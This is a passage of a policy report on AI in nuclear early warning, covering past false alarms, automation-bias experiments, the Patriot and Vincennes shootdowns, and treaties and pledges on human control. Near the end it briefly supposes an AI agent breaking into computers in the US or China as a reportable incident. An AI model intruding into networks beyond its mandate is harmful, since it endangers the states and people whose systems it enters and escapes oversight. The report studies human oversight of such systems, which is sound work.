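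The Defense Innovation Unit asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which would help. A better display would show what the infrared satellites found, what the radar found without cueing, and what the score would be without the intelligence report. It should also distinguish a radar that scanned the area and detected nothing, which is strong evidence against a missile, from one that was switched off or had no view, which is no evidence either way.

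### What happens to the time saved

The faster software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested would save only a few seconds, which would give leaders little extra time to think. Cutting the delay from 5 seconds to 2 would add half a percent to a president's ten minutes. Larger gains would require detecting missiles earlier or working out sooner how many there are and where they are going. Filtering false tracks mainly saves time for crews, because leaders never see most of those tracks.

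Suppose better software confirms a launch two minutes sooner. If the deadline for a decision stays the same, the president has twelve minutes instead of ten and might use the extra two to wait for another radar report. But if commanders also expect an answer two minutes sooner, the president still has ten minutes and may have to decide with less radar evidence.

Official statements tend to emphasise speed. Mishra and Reiner note that US Strategic Command wants AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Medeiros calls rapid use of infrared data critical to "decision dominance", and Combat Forces Command says the new Alaskan radar will shorten reaction time. This emphasis is justified for missile defence, because an interceptor launched too late will miss, and firing at a false track usually wastes only the interceptor.

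A nuclear launch differs from a missile interception because waiting can reveal that there was no attack. The same tracks may be used for both decisions, though, and software built to meet an interceptor's deadline might encourage commanders to impose similar deadlines on everyone else. It would be safer to let the missile-defence system act on an early track while the leaders' conference waited for an independent radar result.

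Waiting would be hardest for a state that expects to lose most of its weapons in an attack. Faster processing could help such a state most, but its leaders would also feel the most pressure to use the time saved to launch sooner.

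## Would human operators catch an AI system's mistake?

In every false missile warning on the public record, someone recognised the error before anyone launched a weapon. Those people could usually consult a second source, and they often had good reason to distrust their computers. AI could weaken both protections. In one experiment, an AI gave wrong advice that people could have checked for themselves. Young adults from the general public followed it about 18 percent of the time, and American officer cadets about 8 percent.

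### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Software for testing the computers had fed a simulated attack into the live display. Earlier false warnings had been less convincing than this one, which looked unmistakably like an all-out strike, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015).

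Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD's computer. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Duty officers held an emergency conference and judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

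The alarm still led NORAD to launch ten fighters and the president's airborne command post to take off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had better access to the facts, though he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

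Seven months later, a 46-cent chip failed in a NORAD computer. The computer routinely sent SAC and the Pentagon messages that gave the number of missiles launched, which was normally "000". On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros turned into 2s, so the messages reported 2 submarine missiles and then 200. SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. Again, the warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

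An official chronology from the National Security Archive indicates that officers took about six minutes to close that day's conference. During the conference, the Atlantic command incorrectly reported signs of submarine missiles, so one of the human checks added an error. The fault returned on 6 June, when false numbers appeared at 19:49. Officers opened a conference at 19:51 and closed it at 19:53. Different screens had shown different numbers of missiles at different times, a clue that the numbers were false.

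One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recalled that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call one night reporting 250 incoming missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball puts it in June 1980. A chip that was turning zeros into 2s could explain a count of 2,200, but not 250.

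### A Soviet satellite and a Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more. The crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but they could not see any launch in the picture from the satellite's sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported that he thought the alarm was false. Investigators reportedly concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

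*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) repeats a popular version of the story, in which Petrov decided not to report the warning to his superiors. But according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the computer had apparently already sent the alarm to the General Staff before Petrov sent his assessment. Podvig thinks that others would probably have recognised the error anyway. Even if they hadn't, the likely next step was a preliminary command, which would have enabled the transmission of a launch order without giving one. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation of an attack, typically from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

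On 25 January 1995, a Russian warning radar detected a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that Norway had launched towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. By all indications the system raised an alarm. The rocket was much larger than any that Norway had previously launched from that site. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to military leaders. Podvig doubts it, because no disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. The public record doesn't establish exactly how Russian officers identified the rocket as harmless, or how many minutes they took. The 1995 incident is therefore a weak example of either human judgment or a narrow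 escape.

### What software could have caught

An AI system that classifies tracks as missile-like or not might have helped, as might one that detects faults in the warning system. How likely each was to help varies from case to case.

| Alarm | Track classifier | Fault detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, test data | Probably no help, since the data imitated a real attack | Very likely, if it compared the display with the sensors |
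| 1980, faulty chip | No help, since there was no track to classify | Yes, and a simple check for corrupted messages might have been enough |
| 1983, Soviet satellite | Possibly, if engineers had trained it on similar lighting | Possibly, though the crew's own equipment check found nothing |
| 1995, research rocket | Limited, since the object really was a rocket | No help, since the radar was working |

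A classifier is most likely to have helped in 1983, but the Soviet Union had accepted the satellite system for service only nine months earlier, so the classifier would have had few examples of unusual lighting to learn from. In 1995, a program that matched radar tracks against launch notices could have identified the rocket without machine learning, if someone had entered the notice.

Agahi argues that AI would be especially useful for recognising faulty sensors, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, however, the sensors worked properly and the errors arose in the computers behind them. A detector that monitored only the sensors would have missed these errors. To catch them, a detector would have had to compare the sensors' data with what officers saw on their screens.

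The human checks relied on comparing the computer's conclusion with the data behind it. American officers could check the computer's summary against the sensors themselves. Petrov's crew had data from only one satellite, but they could look at its picture and interpret it separately from the algorithm.

Petrov also used context. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and that the United States would not begin an attack with a handful of missiles. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that only a few missiles would appear at the start of 1 in 100 real attacks and in half of all false alarms. Seeing only a few missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by 50. The argument would be much weaker in a war, or for a government that feared a small strike aimed at its leaders.

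Finally, operators felt able to doubt the machine. Petrov knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. By contrast, the KGB officers who worked on RYAN had to report alarming signs that they did not believe. A more accurate warning system could make doubt harder, even under the same rules, because an officer would need more confidence to contradict a computer that was almost always right.

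### Why survival is weak evidence

Brown told Carter that another false alert was possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The record supports this confidence only weakly. If each of the four alarms had a 50 percent chance of fooling everyone who mattered, all four would still have ended safely about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). Four safe outcomes therefore can't rule out even that failure rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

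In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile, which led to another emergency conference, according to the National Security Archive. In January 1978 a Soviet commander, without telling his superiors, ran his radar station's combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the station worked. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

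A longer list of alarms that did not lead to war is better evidence, but all of these alarms were false. The list therefore shows that people can reject a false warning, but not how well they can tell a false warning from a real one. It is also subject to selection bias, because if an alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it.

A less famous Soviet incident is a rare known example of a human check failing. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces. According to Podvig, staff at all but one centre recognised the mistake, and the remaining centre put its unit on alert.

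The false display in 1979 could also have come at a worse time. The political scientist Scott Sagan points out, in work that the National Security Archive discusses, that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis might have made American officers more nervous. Such a test was a real possibility. An American background paper from 1980, also from the National Security Archive, mentions some 50 to 60 Soviet test launches. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading in harmless directions, but a few incidents lasted long enough for SAC to take precautions. If a test had coincided with the false display, the sensors would have shown a real launch.

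### When people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when there is good reason to follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined when each occurs by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify military aircraft.

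Participants used the shape of each aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

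Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more suggestible. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right did so over 25 percent of the time.

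Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The advice was right about half the time, and participants got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser. These figures are better evidence of who takes advice than of who relies on it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring over-reliance. They gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

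| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, predicted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow a correct AI answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful for judging how well people catch an AI's mistakes. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to accept the AI's mistakes, even after adjustments for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But they still accepted about 1 in 12.

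The third row suggests that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, but it probably exaggerates the difference. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine possible conditions, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the correct answer a cadet had already chosen, and keeping that answer isn't algorithm aversion.

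The study doesn't show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets knew more about AI, West Point selects its students, and the two surveys took place three years apart. None of the cadets was a missile-warning officer on duty, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Work on civilian experts is somewhat encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine, the bias was much weaker in the studies that also did this. Many of the rest used paid online workers who wanted to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer. Warning officers care a great deal about the answer, but unlike many civilian experts,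 they almost never find out how they would perform when the alarm is real.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when they viewed AI more favourably or when a correction took extra work. A warning display that shows the AI's conclusion at once but puts the sensor data behind several menus would create the same problem.

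The experiments may understate the bias in one respect. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, while an operational system would be wrong far less often. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies.

Trusting a tool more can be worthwhile if the tool is more accurate, but it adds risk if accuracy suddenly falls. Suppose, in another invented example, that an old tool errs 10 percent of the time and crews accept a tenth of its mistakes, so 1 answer in 100 is an uncaught error. A new tool errs only 1 percent of the time, but crews trust it more and accept half of its mistakes, so 1 answer in 200 is an uncaught error. If wartime jamming raised either tool's error rate to 20 percent before crews adjusted, uncaught errors would rise to 2 in 100 with the old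 tool and 10 in 100 with the new one, making the new tool five times as dangerous when mistakes matter most.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March they hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and in April an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Patriot system had wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile built to home in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

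Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking system and the system for recognising friendly aircraft contributed, as did the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews had very little time, and they could have been killed if they had hesitated and the warning had been correct.

The battery that fired on the Tornado had poorer access to other evidence than the officers at NORAD had in 1979. It lacked some of its communications equipment, so it had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. Even a cautious person in that position might have fired, because they would have had little other evidence to weigh against the computer's answer.

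The organisation above the crews was also partly at fault. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistake is the organisation's and not the product of an individual's bias. Training the operator would then do little good. This is a problem for policies that provide for a human in the loop without specifying what that person can see or is free to do. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that the most important dangers come from friction between people and machines working together.

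### When people ignore a correct system

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The passengers would have survived if the crew had trusted the system more.

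In missile warning, the corresponding mistake would be to dismiss a real attack. Each false alarm makes this more likely, because people learn to expect alarms to be false. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that false alarms have often damaged people's trust and performance more than missed detections have. It also notes that most of the studies behind this finding used difficult detection tasks, and that in one comparison, misses and false alarms on easy tasks damaged trust about equally.

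An AI filter that removes most false tracks could make crews take the remaining ones more seriously, but a sensitive new detector that often raised false alarms could teach them to ignore it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 worried some officials for this reason. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

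### Losing the skill to check

McDonnell and colleagues list loss of skill among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk, alongside misplaced trust and unskilled use. People learn to recognise false tracks by examining many of them, so they would get much less practice if software removed 80 percent. The remaining tracks would also tend to be harder, leaving a new officer with fewer easy examples to learn from.

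The crew's loss of skill may not show while the software works. If the software fails, the crew would have five times as many false tracks to examine and less practice at examining them. Nobody seems to have published measurements of this effect in missile-warning crews, so it's hard to know how quickly their skills would fade.

Intelligence analysts could also lose practice at explaining evidence and defending doubts. Research cited in a CIA article (2026) found that intelligence work is a social process as well as an individual one. An analyst who asks a language model for a second opinion instead of a colleague may get an answer sooner, but neither person gets that practice.

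A warning centre could preserve some of its crews' skill by having them work certain shifts without the AI's labels, while supervisors kept the software running as a backup. The centre could also use those shifts to measure how well people perform on their own. Crews would be without a useful tool during these shifts, so the centre should probably schedule them for quiet periods, although this would give crews little practice for busy ones.

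### What might improve human checking

The evidence is mixed on whether displaying the AI's uncertainty would help. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. Comparable members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Among all 9,000 participants, the description also made less difference to people with little trust in AI.

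Even the cadets' response didn't necessarily improve their accuracy, because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A displayed confidence level helps only if it matches how often the system is right, and engineers can't check that for nuclear attacks. A warning display could at least flag a track as unlike anything in the training data, instead of giving it a precise-looking score.

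Having a second person read the data independently has better support from history. Officers caught the 1979 error in under a minute because they had direct lines to the sensors. After the 1980 alarms, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to confirm such warnings before raising alert levels or moving forces, according to the National Security Archive. In a modern version, one officer would assess the sensor data before seeing the AI's answer.

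Participants in both aircraft experiments committed to an answer before the AI advised them, so they may have done better than a crew whose screen shows the AI's label from the start. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs encourage people to verify an answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An AI's fluent explanation of why a track is a missile could therefore do more harm than good.

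Crews could also train on simulated cases with mistakes deliberately planted in the AI's output. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The exercises should include attacks that the AI misses as well as false alarms, or crews may simply learn to disagree with it.

Showing that such training works takes many exercises. To be 95 percent confident that an officer misses fewer than 1 in 100 planted errors, an examiner would need the officer to catch about 300 in a row. At one planted error per shift and 15 shifts a month, that would take about 20 months. Testing crews together would be quicker, but it could hide one officer who performs badly.

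Planted errors could set off a false alarm, as simulated attacks on live systems did in 1978 and 1979. To prevent a repeat, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Training on a separate copy of the system would be safer still, but crews would know they were in an exercise, which would remove much of the surprise.

The most novel remedy is a second AI that looks for reasons an alarm might be false. It could search for scheduled rocket launches, active test software, corrupted messages and sensors that should have detected the missiles but didn't. Such a search could have exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, and the one in 1995 if the Norwegian notice had been available. There seem to be no public tests of such a system with missile-warning crews.

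The value of a second AI that looks for objections to a warning would depend on how often it also objected to real attacks. Suppose it finds a plausible objection to 90 percent of false alarms. If it also objects to 60 percent of real attacks, an objection multiplies the odds that the alarm is false by only 1.5. If it objects to just 5 percent of real attacks, the odds are multiplied by 18. A language model that can argue fluently for any conclusion would probably be closer to the first case. It would be safer to restrict the second AI to facts that an officer can confirm in seconds, such as whether a particular satellite has detected anything, and to have it report when it finds no objection.

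## Do existing rules cover AI used before the launch decision?

Existing rules mostly cover the launch decision. Some official texts also cover the information leaders receive beforehand, but none specifies which tasks a person must do, and most are political statements rather than binding law. A government could keep a promise that humans will decide on nuclear use even if a faulty AI filter prevented those humans from learning about an incoming missile.

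### What Biden and Xi promised

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known commitment in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

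The promise covers only the launch decision. If a filter hid a real missile track from a warning crew, or a language model dropped every "might" from an intelligence report, the president would still make that decision, so neither mistake would break the promise. The two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That could apply to both mistakes, but it gives no standard for judging them.

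### "Critical to informing" a decision

Britain, France and the United States went further in 2022, in a working paper they submitted to a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper covers actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", as quoted in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI study by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025). The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for such actions, and US Strategic Command still used that wording in 2025. Coverage of Admiral Correll's 2026 speeches focuses on integrating AI and on adversaries' use of it rather than on the human role. The American pledge is policy, so a president could change it without asking Congress.

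The word "informing" clearly covers missile warning. It probably covers an intelligence assessment written for the president during a crisis, but perhaps not a machine translation made weeks earlier that shaped the assessment. It mostly does not cover maintenance, unless planners use a model's reliability estimates to choose which missiles to fire.

It is harder to tell which rules cover target identification. The rules for nuclear weapons seem to cover software that selects targets for nuclear war plans. But the Pentagon's rules for conventional weapons require only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Su and colleagues call a lower bar. A conventional command could use AI to find an adversary's nuclear missile launchers under the weaker rule, although the adversary would fear for its deterrent whichever rule applied.

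"Critical" is also undefined. Su and colleagues note that no state has fully explained which actions must be left to humans. The False Track Reduction filter shows why the term is difficult to define. If its test results held in service, it would remove about 5,200 false tracks a month. If removing a track is a critical action, a person has to check all 5,200, and the filter saves little work. If it isn't, the pledge doesn't cover the step at which software could remove a real missile's track. A government could avoid this problem by letting software rank or label tracks but never hide them, though none of these pledges is that specific.

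### American law

Congress addressed AI in nuclear operations in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's central passage, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The passage lists three: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision.

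This covers almost the opposite set of jobs from Strategic Command's pledge. A maintenance model that left faulty capacitors in hundreds of missiles would arguably compromise the functioning of weapons. A warning filter that hid a missile doesn't clearly fit any of the three. That gap may be intentional. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while keeping human judgment over nuclear use.

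The section also has little legal force. Its title, as given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with "Sense of Congress", a label that lawmakers normally use to express an opinion rather than impose a duty.

The following year's act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) highlights a new AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials will write policy on matters including the evaluation of AI. Such a committee could set tests for warning software. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from June 2026, would make it Pentagon policy to maximise the use of AI "to the extent practicable" while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight". A narrower bill from 2023 would have barred federal money only for the last step in the sequence, launching a nuclear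 weapon with an autonomous system.

### The UN resolution

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December. In it, the Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This applies to whole systems rather than a single decision. The preamble also mentions "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and misleading AI outputs, which are the main dangers in warning and intelligence.

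The demand's scope depends on what counts as NC3. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition includes situational awareness, planning, decision-making, and the direction and management of forces. In China, the term refers mainly to the software used in technical command systems. The American definition therefore covers a model that interprets satellite data for missile warning, but the Chinese one might not. The Assembly didn't define "control" or "oversight" either.

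The General Assembly resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind also don't bind states, so the governments that would have to change their behaviour have accepted no obligation.

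The nuclear subject seems to have deterred many governments. On the same day, the Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against both resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that the general resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

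RSIS still sees the nuclear resolution as a useful platform for discussion, and the Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, predicts that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states will limit what the resolution achieves.

### What Trump and Xi added in 2026

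In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), China affirmed in its account of the summit that "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader than the 2024 promise but much vaguer.

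In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI and expected to share ways of testing advanced models before their release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such testing seems more relevant to commercial language models than to a military classifier that nobody will release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency gave a looser version, saying Xi had urged Trump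 to help ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

Unlike the 2024 promise, Bessent's version covers conventional operations, but its requirement that a human be "involved" is easy to meet. People were involved in the strike on the school in Minab, from the wrong database entry to the launch. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

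Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, which promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) picks out commitments on UN reform, fuel, international courts and nuclear war, but none on AI. If the dialogue takes place, it could at least bring the three largest nuclear powers together to discuss AI in missile warning.

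The table gives a reading of how far each text reaches.

| Text | Missile warning | Intelligence analysis | Target identification | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| American, British and French pledge | Yes | Probably, if it reaches leaders | For nuclear war plans | Rarely |
| Section 1638 | Not clearly | No | No | Arguably |
| UN resolution | Yes, on the American definition of NC3 | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
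| Trump and Xi, November 2026 (unwritten) | No | No | Only the decision to launch a major operation | No |

### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia has no clear official position on AI in nuclear operations, according to Su and colleagues. The closest thing is a 2024 interview with Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its land-based missile force. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI his force was introducing for some routine operations had not been fully studied. This objection is practical, so better technology could remove it. His remarks also suggest that Russia is already bringing AI into less sensitive work. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has also called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement", which any rule for the work before a launch decision would have to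 settle.

China has accepted human control over nuclear use but hasn't said what this means for warning or intelligence. This omission would matter more if China planned to launch its missiles while an attack was still on its way, because it would then rely heavily on warning software. The United States claims that China may be moving toward this, and in 2020 a retired colonel from China's missile force said China could already retaliate before enemy weapons landed. Neither is a neutral source, and China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

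India has no clear official position either, although retired officers there have called for human oversight. Only its political council can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council supplies information for the decision. A promise that humans will decide would cover the political council's decision but not any AI tools the executive council uses.

Pakistan has gone slightly further. Along with Britain, France and the United States, it endorsed a 2024 international blueprint on military AI that includes "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. Israel and North Korea have taken no clear position.

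Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle that humans should control decisions to use them. The United States wanted to include this principle in a 2023 declaration on military AI, but dropped it when seeking other countries' support. Officials from non-nuclear states feared that promising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. A rule about testing warning software could avoid this concern because it needn't mention who may order a launch.

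### Tests and limits on software

Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to go beyond general promises of human control and examine each nuclear function separately. The states would identify which features of AI they find destabilising, work out how those features could cause problems in each function, and agree on remedies. One suggestion is to set stricter standards where failure would do more harm, as the European Union does for civilian AI.

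Stricter standards are hardest to meet in missile warning. Suppose a maintenance model may miss 1 fault in 100 and a warning filter may miss 1 missile in 100,000 (both limits are invented). To pass, the maintenance model would need to catch about 300 faults in a row, as with the planted errors for officers. The filter would need to keep about 300,000 real missile tracks in a row, which would take 5,000 years to collect at five real events a month. Testers would have to rely on simulations, or the rule would have to forbid the filter from hiding anything.

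A country's own inspectors could verify the results if they had the right clearances, though a rival government could not. Su and colleagues suggest that independent reviews of nuclear safety measures, like one the United States conducted in 2022, should include AI failures. Militaries would object to publishing error rates, since an adversary could learn which missiles the software tends to miss, but they could publish the standard and keep the results secret.

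Limits on particular uses face a similar problem. Su and colleagues think an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons is achievable soon. It would also cover vehicles able to carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Nobody is thought to operate such a weapon yet, so states would give up little by agreeing to a ban, but it would not affect missile warning, intelligence analysis, maintenance or target identification. A more relevant limit might forbid software from hiding warning tracks or factoring intelligence reports into a sensor score. But rivals could not tell whether anyone obeyed it, and commanders might resist losing the speed the software provides. Su and colleagues think broad bans are unlikely because states want the advantages AI could bring.

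They also propose a shutdown mechanism for nuclear AI, modelled on a promise that technology companies made in Seoul in 2024. Switching off a warning filter is safe only if the crew can handle five times as many false tracks.

### A warning channel without AI

Officers quickly recognized that the 1979 attack warning was false because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computer. A rule could require every nuclear-armed state to keep a similar channel that carries satellite and radar data to senior officers without using machine learning.

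Inspectors could test this in an exercise on a separate copy of the network. They would plant a false attack in the AI system and see whether officers noticed that the other channel showed no attack. A foreign government would have to accept the results without checking them. It might still believe them, because a state benefits from maintaining the channel whatever its rivals do.

The military objection is serious. Some hypersonic missiles may be so faint that only the AI system detects them, and officers who had learned to trust the simpler channel could then dismiss a real attack. To avoid this, they would need to know which missiles each channel can detect, and that information would be among the most secret a warning organisation has.

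### Reporting incidents

The planned US–China incident channel could cover incidents involving AI used before a launch decision, but its scope is unsettled. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

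A state can often detect an intrusion into its own networks, so it could tell whether the other side had failed to report one. But it would probably never learn that the other side's warning model had mistaken a cloud for a missile. The other side would have good reason not to disclose the mistake, because doing so would reveal a weakness.

A government could get around some of this by reporting the effects of an error without explaining the software that caused it. After a false alarm, for example, it could say that its warning system had malfunctioned and that its bombers were staying on the ground. The other government could check the bombers by satellite.

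Su and colleagues think a hotline for AI-related operations could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. During their conflict in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. That is too short for a hotline call, so it would have been more useful for India to avoid targets so close to nuclear command centres.

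### Restraint in targeting nuclear forces

A promise by states not to target one another's second-strike forces, as Gottemoeller proposes, would be nearly impossible to verify, and so would a ban on software that finds those forces. Su and colleagues instead suggest rules for behaviour, drawing on Soviet–American agreements from 1972 and 1989 that set procedures for dangerous encounters between the two countries' forces. The rules could apply to provocative uses of AI, such as an Australian, British and American trial of AI to track Chinese submarines by sonar, and a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that imaged an American naval base.

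A rule could forbid uncrewed vessels from following another country's missile submarines, whatever software the vessels carried. Su and colleagues also suggest preventing the use of drones to target nuclear infrastructure. Ships and drones are much easier to observe than computer code, so states would be more likely to detect violations.

Navies would object that they need to track submarines in a conventional war, and that they can't always tell which ones carry nuclear missiles. Enforcement would also be awkward, because a navy that complained about a drone following its submarine would confirm where the submarine was. It might have to wait to complain until the submarine had escaped.
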